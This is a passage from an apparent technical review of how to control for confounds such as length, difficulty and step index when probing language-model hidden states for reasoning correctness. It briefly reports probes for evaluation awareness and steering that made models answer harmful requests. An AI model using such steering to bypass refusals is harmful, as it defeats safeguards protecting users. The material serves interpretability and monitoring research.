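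Suppose 100 short traces include 90 correct ones, 100 long traces include 30, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.5 among the short traces and 0.7 among the long. The short band has 900 pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace, and the long band has 2,100. Weighting by pairs gives a stratified AUROC of 0.64, rather than the simple average of 0.60. These 3,000 within-band pairs are a subset of the 9,600 possible pairs. A study should report the share of pairs it uses, because a result based on a few percent of them describes an unusual subset of the data.

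The method assumes that answers inside a band are alike on z. Wide bands break this assumption. Imagine that trace length, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is spread evenly, and that a trace of length x is correct with probability 1 − x. A score that reads nothing but length has an AUROC of 0.83. After sorting into k equal bands, its stratified AUROC is

½ + k/(2k² + 1),

which is 0.72 with two bands, 0.60 with five and 0.55 with ten. A probe that scores 0.60 inside five length bands may therefore be reading only length. The remedy is to compute the surface feature's own AUROC inside the same bands and compare the probe with that number instead of with 0.5.

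In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) report this check. They gave four models questions with retrieved passages, and collected faithful answers along with answers containing a planted claim that the passages didn't support. They then matched the two groups within word-count bins. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, length alone had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530, while the answer's perplexity had 0.81 to 0.91, so length can't explain perplexity's result. But the planted claims came from a separate prompt that asked the model for one unsupported change, and such an edit may look improbable just because the model wouldn't normally write it. On 875 human-annotated answers, perplexity's average AUROC was only 0.584.

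Matching on one variable does not control for the others. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. The usual training set contrasts benchmark questions with chat messages, and in this study the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat message 113. Devbunova matched the lengths across 30 bins and trained a probe on 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probe still classified 94.5% of chat messages as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format, so it was detecting format.

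Devbunova then added test prompts in a casual format and chat messages in benchmark format to the training data, so that format no longer predicted the label. The error on rewritten chat messages fell to 7.2%. This design is better than matching afterwards because training no longer rewards the probe for using format. However, a prompt's source still identified its label, because all the ordinary-use prompts came from one collection of chats and all the test prompts came from other datasets.

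Splitting traces into bands also quickly leaves too little data in each cell. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether, among traces with similar lengths and initial chances of success, their probe missed failures with a fatal step more often than failures another attempt could have fixed. Four bands for chance of success and three for length made twelve cells, but only five cells for the smaller model and eight for the larger had at least 30 fixable failures. The difference had the expected sign in all five and in seven of the eight. Five variables with five bands each would make 3,125 cells.

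A practical way around this is to train the baseline classifier on z and band answers only by its predicted probability. Answers in one band can differ in length and confidence, but the baseline assigns them similar probabilities of being correct. The result therefore depends on how good the baseline is.

### Subtracting surface features from the hidden state

Residualisation tries to remove z from the hidden state itself. The researcher fits a linear regression that predicts every number in h from z, with a matrix of coefficients B, and keeps what the prediction leaves over:

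r = h − Bz.

Here z includes a constant, and B is the matrix that minimises the average squared length of r on the training questions. The researcher then trains a new probe on r. If it still predicts correctness, the signal isn't just a linear function of z. The researcher should fit B on the training questions only, because fitting it on all the data lets the test answers influence the training residuals, which can even push a probe below chance.

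The regression removes only straight-line effects. Suppose length, on a suitable scale, takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and one number in the hidden state equals the square of length. The covariance between the two is

E[L³] − E[L]·E[L²] = 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0.

The regression therefore gives length a coefficient of zero and removes only the average. If 90% of medium-length traces are correct and 50% of the very short and very long ones are, a probe on r has an AUROC of 0.69 from length alone. A linear length baseline would have an AUROC of 0.5, so it would miss the problem too. Adding squared terms to z helps, but a separate indicator for each length band is better because it can follow any curve. Even then, a nonlinear probe might detect that the hidden states vary more at some lengths than at others, because the regression removes only averages.

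Residualisation also leaves behind whatever z measures badly. Suppose h contains the true difficulty D, and z is a rating equal to D plus an error that varies as much as D does. The best coefficient is ½, so

r = D − ½(D + error) = ½(D − error).

The remaining signal still has a correlation of 0.71 with difficulty. Most difficulty measures are rough, including human ratings and the number of proof steps, so a signal that remains after controlling for them may still reflect difficulty. The gain over a baseline and the banding method have the same weakness.

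A researcher can subtract the variables from the probe's score instead of from the hidden state. Subhnil and colleagues regressed five variables out of their probe's log odds: trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the larger, so the linear effects of these variables don't account for the whole score. But the regression didn't include the eleven text features, and a reader could still predict much of the remainder from the text.

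### A fall to chance that followed from the design

Residualisation can also fail in the opposite direction, by removing a real signal along with the confound. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. They used 250 questions for each kind of reasoning, with each kind drawn from a different benchmark. A linear probe on the layer 32 state at the last prompt token identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

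They then regressed the question's source benchmark, its number of answer options, and the length of the model's response out of the hidden states. A new probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against a chance level of 33.3%. They conclude that the original separation was entirely due to format.

The fall would have happened whatever the hidden states contained, because the benchmark is identical to the label. A regression with one indicator per benchmark makes the residuals average to zero within each benchmark, and so within each kind of reasoning. Take a logistic regression on these residuals, starting from weights of zero, which give each kind a probability of ⅓. The slope of its loss for kind k is

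⅓ Σ r_i − Σ r_i (over answers of kind k only) = 0 − 0 = 0.

The loss function has a single minimum, so weights of zero are the best fit and the probe can only guess. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks B slightly and leaves the averages close to zero but not exactly zero. A model with a perfect internal representation of deduction would have given the same result.

The subtraction makes the three clusters of hidden states overlap, but they still differ. Sahoo and colleagues estimated that the deductive cluster varied along about 21 independent directions and the abductive one along about 34, so a nonlinear classifier could probably still tell them apart.

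Their other checks have the same limit. A probe for the benchmark necessarily reached 100% too. The original probe stayed near 100% when they limited the data to the two benchmarks with four options, but those benchmarks still had different labels. They also report 33.3% accuracy from the number of options alone, which is chance, yet treat it as a sign that the feature is easy to exploit. A rule that assigns every two-option question to abduction and all others to deduction would get 66.7%.

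The study shows that its data can't separate reasoning type from benchmark, which undermines the usual reading of the 100% result. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the benchmark may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work a run that removes only option count and response length. A better test would use several kinds of reasoning within one benchmark.

Correctness studies can make the same mistake in less obvious ways. If z contains an indicator for each question and the study has one trace per question, the regression reproduces every hidden state exactly and r is zero everywhere. If z records whether a trace hit the token limit, the grader marked all such traces wrong, and most errors are truncations, then z largely determines correctness. A quick check is to compute the AUROC of z alone before residualising. If it is close to 1, a fall to chance after residualisation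 was inevitable and is not evidence about h.

### Controlling for the effects of reasoning

Because a mistake can lengthen a trace, controlling for length can remove the signal the probe should detect. Suppose half the attempts at one question contain a mistake, and the hidden state records perfectly which ones do. A mistake always makes the answer wrong and makes the trace long nine times in ten, while only one correct trace in ten is long. Length alone then has an AUROC of 0.90, so adding the hidden state raises it by only 0.10. If every mistake led to a long trace and nothing else did, the gain would be zero, the length bands would contain no pairs of correct and incorrect traces to compare, and the residuals would be zero, even though the probe would still be detecting the quality of the reasoning.

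Good reasoning can also change length. A model that checks its work writes more and is right more often, so controlling for length would remove the evidence of checking.

Controlling for a variable that the reasoning affects, such as length, can also create a signal that wasn't there, which statisticians call collider bias. Suppose half the questions are hard, the model makes a mistake in half of its traces on both easy and hard questions, and a trace is long if the question is hard or the trace contains a mistake. A probe that detects only question difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 over all traces, because difficulty doesn't predict mistakes. But among long traces, all those on easy questions contain a mistake, compared with half of those on hard questions, so the probe's difficulty score ranks correct traces above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75. The short traces are all correct, so they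 contain no pairs of correct and incorrect traces to compare, and the stratified AUROC is also 0.75.

It is reasonable to control for anything settled before the model began to reason, such as the question's features and the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and for the position where the probe reads. Total length and confidence in the final answer are different, because the reasoning helps determine them. Token confidence inside the prefix is a hard case, since a mistake the model has already made may have lowered it. For such variables, a study can report the gain with and without the control. Omitting the control overstates the gain if the probe reads a confound, while including it may understate the gain if the probe reads the reasoning. If the two results agree, the choice of whether to control matters little. If they differ widely, only an experiment that changes one variable at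 a time, such as one using minimal pairs or added filler, can determine what the probe reads.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

The methods so far ask whether h contains more than z. Control tasks check whether the probe is simply memorising labels. The random-label experiment mentioned earlier comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who worked on probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave each distinct word one random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Selectivity is the difference

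accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Popular probes weren't selective on ELMo, an early language model. Restricting them with dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't make them more selective, but other restrictions did. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second, but much less selective. Choosing a layer by its raw score can therefore favour one where more of the accuracy comes from the probe itself.

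The control also assumes that a hidden state can't contain random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe reached 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. Hidden states encode word identity, so a word's random tag may be easy to predict from them, in which case high control accuracy comes partly from the states. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the design for another reason. A control task gives a word like "love" one fixed tag, though it can be a noun or a verb, so the best model for the task is a pure memoriser that has little in common with a model of language.

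Control tasks don't transfer directly to correctness, because questions, unlike words, don't recur in the test data if the researcher splits by question. If each question had a random label, every probe would score 0.5 on the test set, however powerful it was. The random labels have to belong to something that recurs, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this for probes that predict whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Position is a confound there because patches from early positions succeed more often.

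One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label while keeping the overall success rate unchanged. A probe can do well on this task only by detecting a state's position in the chain. The other control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, as described earlier for step indices. Each control probe has the same design and weight penalty as the real one. On the layers in the main analysis, all 50 real probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on an 8B Llama model and 0.263 on a 7B Qwen model. The real probes therefore separated successes from failures at the same position, though other differences between those states could still be responsible.

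A correctness probe that reads only trace length would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property itself, which is too generous for a correctness probe.

Shuffling the labels across the whole dataset has the same limit. It breaks the link between correctness and every other variable, including the confounds, so it tests only whether a score is better than chance and overfitting would produce. Sahoo and colleagues ran 5,000 such shuffles and found their probe's perfect accuracy significant at p < 0.0002, but the probe may only have been identifying the benchmark.

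Shuffled-label controls are still worth running, because probes trained on shuffled labels don't always score at the theoretical chance rate. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, where random choice would succeed 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin didn't find out why. The layer 8 probe beat its own shuffled version by only 0.06 on Ouro's first pass through the layers and 0.19 on the fourth. Each control used a single shuffle, so it gives only a rough baseline. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times would show how much that baseline varies.

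### Which claim each method supports

No single method can show that a probe's signal reflects the content of the reasoning. The case is strongest when hidden states improve on a well-trained baseline built from features measured no later than the probe's reading point, and the probe also separates correct from incorrect attempts at the same question after accounting for length and timing.

| Method | Claim that a positive result supports | What could still explain the result |
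|---|---|---|
| AUROC(h) − AUROC(z) | The probe predicts better than this baseline | A stronger classifier on the same features |
| Gain from adding h to z, including conditional probing | Hidden states hold usable information that this classifier didn't get from z | Features missing from z or measured badly, or a stronger reader of the text |
| Stratified AUROC, bands of similar z | The probe separates right from wrong among answers that are alike on z | Differences inside wide bands, unmeasured variables, or collider bias |
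| Stratified AUROC, one band per question | The probe detects more than question difficulty | Length, timing or confidence that differs between attempts |
| Residualisation, r = h − Bz | The signal isn't a linear function of z | Curved effects or a noisy measure of the confound |
| Control task with one random label per position | The probe detects more than position | Any other confound |
| Labels shuffled within each position | The probe separates right from wrong at the same position | Length, confidence or difficulty |
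| Labels shuffled across the whole dataset | The score isn't luck or overfitting | Every confound |

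## Applying the checks to models that reason in vectors

Most of the surface features in the baselines so far, such as token counts and log-probabilities, come from text. A latent reasoning model writes little or nothing while it reasons, so some of these features disappear and others take a new form. This also changes which comparisons a researcher can make.

### What takes the place of length and step index

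Coconut and CODI usually produce six latent thoughts per question. All traces then have the same length, so neither trajectory length nor the step index can separate correct traces from incorrect ones. The step index is still easy to find in the states. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, plotted both models' thoughts along the directions of greatest variation. Those directions separated early steps from late ones, but the average paths of correct and incorrect traces in Coconut nearly overlapped.

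Two other quantities can vary where length can't. One is the speed of convergence, meaning how soon the state stops changing. A researcher can measure it as the first step at which the relative change

‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖ / ‖h_t‖

falls below a threshold, or as the first step after which the answer decoded from the state stays the same. Neither measure needs the correct answer. The other quantity is the distance travelled, the sum of the changes from step to step. Hard questions may take longer to settle, so both quantities can carry question difficulty in the way that token count does. They belong in the list of surface features z.

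| Confound in written reasoning | Coconut and CODI | Huginn and Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Step index | Which latent thought the probe reads | Pass number, plus position in the text |
| Trajectory length | The same for every trace; speed of convergence and distance travelled vary | Length of the written response, plus speed of convergence |
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the answer tokens, or of tokens decoded from a thought | Probabilities of the written tokens, or of tokens decoded after each pass |
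| Question difficulty | No direct within-question comparison | Within-question comparison possible |

The last row follows from the fact that Coconut and CODI compute each latent thought from the question and the earlier thoughts, with no random sampling. Two attempts at the same question therefore share all six thoughts and differ only in the tokens the model samples afterwards. A probe on the thoughts must give both attempts the same score, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5 whatever it detects.

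A researcher can create variation in the model's answers by adding a little noise to the question's input vectors and keeping the questions on which some answers change. Duraipandian and colleagues added such noise to measure stability and found that it moved the thoughts further on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right, except at the highest noise level.

Without such noise, the most informative baseline is again a probe on the end-of-prompt hidden state. If a probe on the thoughts does no better, the latent steps add no information the probe can use.

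### A near-perfect score on Huginn

Huginn starts each computation from random noise, so different random seeds give different latent trajectories for the same question. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) sampled several answers per problem this way, with 32 passes on each token, and trained a classifier to predict from the states whether the answer was right. Five samples per training problem were enough for most datasets, but they drew 50 for MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks with only 374 training problems. They also trained 32 versions of the classifier, where version t used only the states from the first t passes.

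When the classifier saw all 32 passes, its AUROC was 0.987 on SVAMP, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and 0.807 on MBPP. The AUROC rose with the number of passes and then levelled off. Du and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts contain rich signals of correctness and that a classifier can detect them from the first few steps.

However, the classifier uses states from the whole response even when t is small, because it averages over every token and t counts only the passes on each token. Even at t = 1, the average includes the state from the first pass on the last token, which Huginn makes only after writing the rest of the response. The classifier may therefore be checking a finished answer, as Kirin's probe could have been when it read everything before the final-answer line.

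Du and colleagues also averaged over only the first or last ten tokens, which gives a rough idea of when the signal appears. They trained the same kind of classifier on the layers of four ordinary language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Huginn, first 10 tokens | Huginn, last 10 tokens | Huginn, all tokens | Four ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 0.980 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.899 to 0.992 |
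| GSM8K | 0.742 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.851 to 0.868 |
| MBPP | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.807 | 0.794 to 0.882 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.671 | 0.708 to 0.773 |

On GSM8K, much of the signal arrives late in the response, where the answer is, while on SVAMP nearly all of it is present in the first ten tokens. Huginn took about 6 seconds per problem on SVAMP and 40 seconds on GSM8K, so the first ten tokens may already include the result on SVAMP. The last column shows that scores like these don't require latent reasoning.

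Question difficulty could explain the whole SVAMP result. With 32 passes, Huginn's sampled answers were all wrong on 454 of the 1,000 test problems, all right on 486, and mixed on only 60. If each problem has 20 answers, the number Du and colleagues sampled at test time, and the mixed problems split evenly, a score based only on how often Huginn solves each problem has an AUROC of 0.998, which is higher than the classifier's. Only 6,000 of the 100 million pairs of right and wrong answers come from the same problem, so the pooled AUROC barely measures whether the classifier can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

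SVAMP may also make difficulty unusually easy to learn, because its problems are systematic variations of a set of seed problems. Splitting by problem can still put variants of one seed in both the training and the test data. Villuri and colleagues avoided this kind of leak by holding out whole logical structures.

Du and colleagues provide better evidence by letting the classifier help choose one of 20 answers to each problem, a choice that matters only on mixed problems. On SVAMP, a single random answer was right 51.7% of the time and the chosen answer 53.8%. Since the model always got 486 problems right, random choice succeeded on about 31 of the 60 mixed problems and the classifier on about 52. Choosing by the model's confidence succeeded on about 38. The classifier therefore separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which the AUROC couldn't show.

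It is unclear what information the classifier relied on. The AUROC results have no baseline for length or token confidence, and the selection test has a baseline only for confidence. A right and a wrong answer to the same problem are also different texts, so states averaged over the answers would differ even if the latent reasoning contained no sign of quality.

Length also enters some of the other evidence directly. Du and colleagues report that correct trajectories have a lower effective rank, which they interpret as less noise. They compute it from the matrix of states for one response, which has a row for each token:

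effective rank = exp(−Σ q_i log q_i), with q_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j,

where the σ_i are the singular values, which measure how far the rows spread in each independent direction. If the L rows were equally long and at right angles to each other, all the singular values would be equal and the effective rank would be exactly L. A shorter response would then look less noisy just because it is shorter. They also report higher entropy for correct trajectories and interpret it as richer information. But this entropy is the same formula applied to the squares of the singular values, without the exponential. Two such similar measures moving in opposite directions are weak support for "more information with less noise".

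The classifier is also far larger than an ordinary probe. It is a two-layer transformer with a hidden size of 5,280, an inner size of 17,920 and roughly 600 million weights, so the shuffled-label controls described earlier are particularly important.

Running Huginn for more passes also makes the within-question comparison harder, because fewer questions have both right and wrong answers. On SVAMP, 136 problems had both with 16 passes, 86 with 24 and 60 with 32. The starting noise seems to matter less as the computation converges, so the final state increasingly depends on the question alone. Du and colleagues suggest that overthinking causes the loss of variety.

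### Moving a probe from one loop to another

Ouro applies the same layers up to four times, and Kirin calls each pass a loop. The loop number is a step index, and it can become a confound if the model stops early on easy tokens. Fourth-loop states then exist mostly for tokens that are hard for the model, and a probe on the last available state could infer difficulty from the loop number. Kirin avoided this by running all four loops on every token and training a separate probe for each loop.

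These probes ranked finished candidate answers to the same question. They did not predict whether Ouro's own reasoning would succeed. The test covered five areas, including mathematics and coding, with 120 groups of answers in each. If h_A and h_B are the average states over two candidate answers, the score is w·(h_A − h_B). The probe succeeds on a group if its top choice is among the best answers, which would happen 28% of the time by chance.

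At layer 8 of 48, accuracy was 40% on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. The third-loop accuracy matched that of probes on the last layers at the fourth loop. Accuracy rose similarly at layers 16 and 24, and in three other versions of Ouro. In Huginn, accuracy rose from 33% on the first pass to 44% on the eighth, but the model usually runs 32 passes.

Because the candidates answer the same question, difficulty can't explain these results. Text length can't either, because choosing the longest answer succeeded 26% of the time and choosing the shortest 23%. But many of the wrong candidates in coding and mathematics were correct answers that someone had deliberately corrupted, so the probe may partly detect signs of tampering. When Kirin used the ranking probes to find the correct answers among Ouro's own samples, on only 16 questions, they did no better than chance, with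 AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.48. The loop results therefore apply to judging a given text and may not hold for a correctness probe.

Kirin's method of testing the probes applies more generally. A probe trained on one loop can't use the loop number, because it never varies in the training data, but it can rely on something specific to that loop, such as how close the state is to settling after four passes. To check for this, Kirin applied each probe without retraining to states from another loop, keeping the candidate answers the same and changing only the step index. A probe that relied on loop-specific features should fall to chance, while one that reads the quality of the answer should keep working if the model represents quality in the same direction on every loop.

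The table gives the change in accuracy compared with a probe trained on the loop where the test took place.

| Layer | First-loop probe on the fourth loop | Fourth-loop probe on the first loop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.211 | −0.045 |
| 16 | −0.131 | −0.021 |
| 24 | −0.108 | +0.009 |

The simplest explanation is that the first loop contains the same quality signal as the fourth in a weaker form, so a probe trained on the first loop gets only a noisy estimate of the direction. The last column shows that at layers 16 and 24, a fourth-loop probe did about as well on the first loop as a probe trained there. It would have been useless there if the two loops used unrelated directions. Kirin added this column after concluding in an earlier version of the paper that the first loop stores quality in a different form, as the middle column alone suggests.

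The results at layer 8 are less clear. The fourth-loop probe's accuracy there was about 36% on the first loop, hardly better than the 35% of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was 0.27, but this is inconclusive because a noisy estimate of the same direction would also give a low value.

Studies that move a correctness probe between loops should report calibration as well as AUROC. Suppose every state on loop t equals a part that depends on the answer plus a vector c_t that only marks the loop. Kirin's score subtracts one state from the other, which cancels c_t. An ordinary correctness probe does not, so moving it from loop 4 to loop 1 shifts all its scores by w·(c_1 − c_4), where w is the probe's weight vector. A nonzero shift changes every predicted probability but leaves the AUROC within loop 1 the same.

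The other limit is that successful transfer between loops rules out only the step index and loop-specific features as explanations for a probe's accuracy. A response's length and a question's difficulty are the same on every loop, so a probe that relies on either could still transfer perfectly.

### Distance travelled is not a measure of quality

It is tempting to treat the distance that latent thoughts travel as the amount of reasoning a model does. Duraipandian and colleagues measured it for Coconut and CODI on 8,792 GSM8K problems, with six thoughts z_1 to z_6 per problem:

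distance = Σ ‖z_{t+1} − z_t‖, summed over the five transitions.

They say this reflects reasoning effort, and conclude that more work in the latent space goes with correct answers in Coconut, while shorter and simpler paths lead to correct answers in CODI. If that is right, a monitor that learned from Coconut to rate long paths as correct would favor wrong answers on CODI.

But their appendix contradicts the claim about CODI. It describes correct answers as having slightly longer paths in both models, with and without extra training that ties each thought to a written step. They report no AUROC or significance test for the difference, so even its direction in CODI is uncertain. Neither account supports using distance as a measure of quality, because the difference is small in one and changes sign between models in the other.

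The design also leaves other explanations open. The study ran each problem once without random sampling, so it compares only different questions and can't separate reasoning quality from question difficulty. It combined the GSM8K training and test sets, and about 85% of the problems come from the training set. Both models had trained on data derived from GSM8K, so some correct answers may come from memory, and remembered problems could have their own typical path length.

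Distance also depends on scale. Doubling every state doubles the distance without changing the reasoning, provided later layers adjust for it. CODI's distances were larger than Coconut's overall, but this could be only because its vectors are larger.

Direction has a similar problem. Duraipandian and colleagues measured the cosine between consecutive changes and found mostly negative values for CODI, which means that the path tended to reverse. Six unrelated vectors would give the same result, because the changes z_3 − z_2 and z_2 − z_1 both contain z_2, with opposite signs. If the vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, the dot product of the two changes is −‖z‖² and each change has a squared length of 2‖z‖², so the cosine is −½.

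In written reasoning, the link between distance and trace length complicates Vilas and colleagues' signals. Fixing the number of latent thoughts removes that link, so the latent version is the cleaner measurement. It still needs a baseline that includes the end-of-prompt state, the size of the vectors and the speed of convergence.

### A control model without the feedback

A pattern in latent thoughts might come from the feedback loop, or it might appear in any model that learned the same task with spare token positions. Aswal and colleagues separated these possibilities with a control model that replaces the latent thoughts with learned placeholder tokens and so has no feedback. The control shares Coconut's format and staged training, and it can still use the extra positions for computation.

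Another version of Coconut keeps the feedback but, 30% of the time, trains on examples from other stages of the curriculum. All of these models started from GPT-2 small and were trained separately for each task.

They first tested for a search through a graph, which Hao and colleagues had seen in Coconut. After each thought, they made the model continue with the word "Every" and measured how much probability it gave to each concept at the next depth of the graph. In Coconut, the probability of the concept on the correct path rose with each thought, and the spread over candidates fell. The control model showed the same trend without any feedback. The version of Coconut with the altered curriculum showed the reverse trend, although its feedback was intact. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training curriculum than on the feedback.

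The second pattern was that CODI's thoughts contain intermediate arithmetic results. Aswal and colleagues multiplied the last-layer state at each thought by the model's output matrix and checked whether the resulting tokens matched a number from the written solution. The control model matched more often than CODI. In every model, the match between the order of the thoughts and that of the solution steps weakened quickly along the chain, which counts against the idea that each thought performs one step.

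Neither result means that latent thoughts are useless. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts at test time, the effect depended on the task:

| Model | Graph search | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control with placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
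| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On graph search, most models did as well without their thoughts as with them. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without its thoughts, while the version with the altered curriculum did better without them. The control had the lowest arithmetic accuracy of the four models, so the feedback may help with arithmetic even though it isn't needed to produce the decodable pattern.

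The same design would work for correctness probes, with one probe trained on Coconut's thoughts and another on the control's placeholders, each using its own model's correctness labels. If both probes reach the same AUROC, latent reasoning isn't necessary for the signal, which could come from the question. The two models make different mistakes at different rates, so a safer comparison is how much each probe improves on a probe of its own model's end-of-prompt state.

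Aswal and colleagues also found that the thoughts can be almost static. On graph search, copying the previous thought gave the best prediction of the next one in Coconut, CODI and the control. The six thoughts then amount to roughly one observation, so training a probe on all six adds little information. Distance travelled would be close to zero, and differences in it would be mostly noise. On arithmetic, Coconut's and CODI's thoughts changed in ways that a small neural network could partly predict, while the control's stayed nearly static.

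### Swapping and erasing latent thoughts

If the answer depends on the content of the thoughts, changing the thoughts should change the answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in writing or in five Coconut-style latent thoughts. They then gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy with written reasoning fell from 63–75% to 24–43%. With latent thoughts, accuracy changed by at most 3.4 percentage points, and only 8–23% of the answers changed.

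The thoughts evidently had little influence on these answers. A correctness probe on them could still score well, because the thoughts are derived from the question and can reflect its difficulty, but it would be reading states that the model barely needs. The study trained its models on logic problems from ProntoQA and tested them on knowledge questions. Those questions may need recall more than step-by-step reasoning, so the thoughts could matter more on the task the models were trained for. Written reasoning also often ends with a conclusion, which a model may copy from the wrong trace.

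Their other experiment changed the states along the direction of a probe for harmful requests, to see whether the model would then answer them. In two Llama models, this worked on 50% and 58% of requests when they changed states in the written reasoning, and on 5% and 0% when they changed the latent thoughts. In a Qwen model, the rates were similar, at 12% and 10%. The comparison also favours written reasoning, because a written trace usually has many more than five tokens to change. The test concerns refusals, so it is weak evidence about the quality of reasoning.

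Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They replaced one of the six thoughts with a vector of zeros, let the model compute the rest, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed in at least 10% to 20% of cases for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it mostly changed in fewer than 10%. The effect varied by step, was often largest in the middle steps, and was smaller in the stronger models.

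This difference between arithmetic and commonsense questions agrees with Aswal and colleagues' results. A changed answer isn't always a loss, since a wrong answer can become right. The model also never sees a vector of zeros in normal use, so some answers may change because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because the missing thought held useful content. Aswal and colleagues used a gentler method, running the model on a different question and then putting back the thoughts from the original question. Restoring all six thoughts moved the output of Coconut and CODI much of the way back towards the original answer on arithmetic, but had no effect on graph search.

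Li and colleagues also stopped the latent reasoning after step k and decoded an answer. They report the share of questions the model had answered correctly at step k or earlier. On CommonsenseQA this share rose quickly and levelled off, while on GSM8K it often kept rising until the sixth step. The share cannot fall as k increases, because a question still counts as correct if the model's answer later becomes wrong. A model that guessed at random among five options at each of six steps would reach 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%. Finding the first step with a correct answer also requires knowing that answer, so a probe study that read the states at that step would repeat the mistake of letting the cut depend on the label. The step after which the decoded answer stops changing is a safer choice.

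Finally, they measured how much erasing one step changed the answer distribution decoded at each later step. In models that reason in writing, most of the influence went from one step to the next, but in latent models it often went straight from an early thought to the last. A probe that reads only one middle thought could therefore miss information that the answer depends on. Reading all six thoughts is safer, as long as each question counts as one observation.

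### Thoughts that hold intermediate results

Other studies attribute a larger role to latent thoughts, including two that Duraipandian and colleagues summarise. Liang and Pan found that CODI can retrieve the intermediate fact in a question that links several facts, although it compresses or skips steps on longer chains. Goyal and colleagues found that CODI's thoughts alternate between storing values and computing with them. These results are compatible with the control model's, because thoughts can hold intermediate results for reasons other than the feedback loop.

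Du and colleagues gave Huginn one-digit arithmetic problems and decoded its five most likely tokens every 16 passes, at the position where the answer should appear. For (3 × 2) + 1, the top token was 6 after 32 and 48 passes and 7 after 64, so the model seems to have computed the product first and then the sum. For (8 − 2) + 2, the top token was 6 from pass 32 to pass 64, so it seems to have computed the first step and stopped there. All six of their examples are hand-picked, and they don't report how often the pattern occurs.

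If this pattern is common, some wrong answers from a looped model are unfinished calculations. The correctness label then depends on the number of passes, just as a label for written reasoning can depend on the token limit. At Huginn's default of 32 passes, the top token was wrong in all three examples that Du and colleagues present as correct. A probe could predict such errors by detecting that the state hasn't settled. That would help in deciding when to run more passes, but it wouldn't show that the probe had found a mistake.

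Running the model for longer and relabelling the answers would separate unfinished calculations, which the extra passes correct, from errors that remain. The remaining errors are better material for a correctness probe. On SVAMP, doubling the number of passes from 16 to 32 raised Huginn's accuracy only from 50.3% to 51.7%, so too few passes explain few of its errors on those problems, at least within that range.

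## Testing whether the signal affects answers or improves decisions

Passing the checks described so far doesn't show that the model uses the signal or that the score improves decisions. To test whether the model uses the signal, a researcher changes the hidden state along the probed direction and measures whether the answers improve. To test whether the score helps, the researcher leaves the model unchanged and uses the score to make decisions, such as which answers to accept.

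### Pushing states along a correctness direction

Changing hidden states in a chosen direction while the model generates is called steering. Yuan and colleagues steered with their error probe, whose weights w point towards wrong answers. With ŵ as w scaled to length 1, they replaced the state h by

h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ,

where α sets the strength. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 53% without steering, 55% or 56% for α up to 5, and 47% at α = 8. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 60% to at most 64%, also at α = 8. If the test used their 200 held-out problems, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so neither the gain of 4 points nor the loss of 6 is clear.

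The formula also limits what we can conclude from the result. It multiplies the state's component along ŵ by 1 − α, so at α = 8 the component changes sign and becomes seven times as large. A negative component, which counts as evidence of a correct answer, becomes a large positive one. Strong settings therefore push good reasoning towards the error side as readily as they push bad reasoning away from it. Yuan and colleagues report no test with a random direction, so an equally large push in any direction might have caused the loss.

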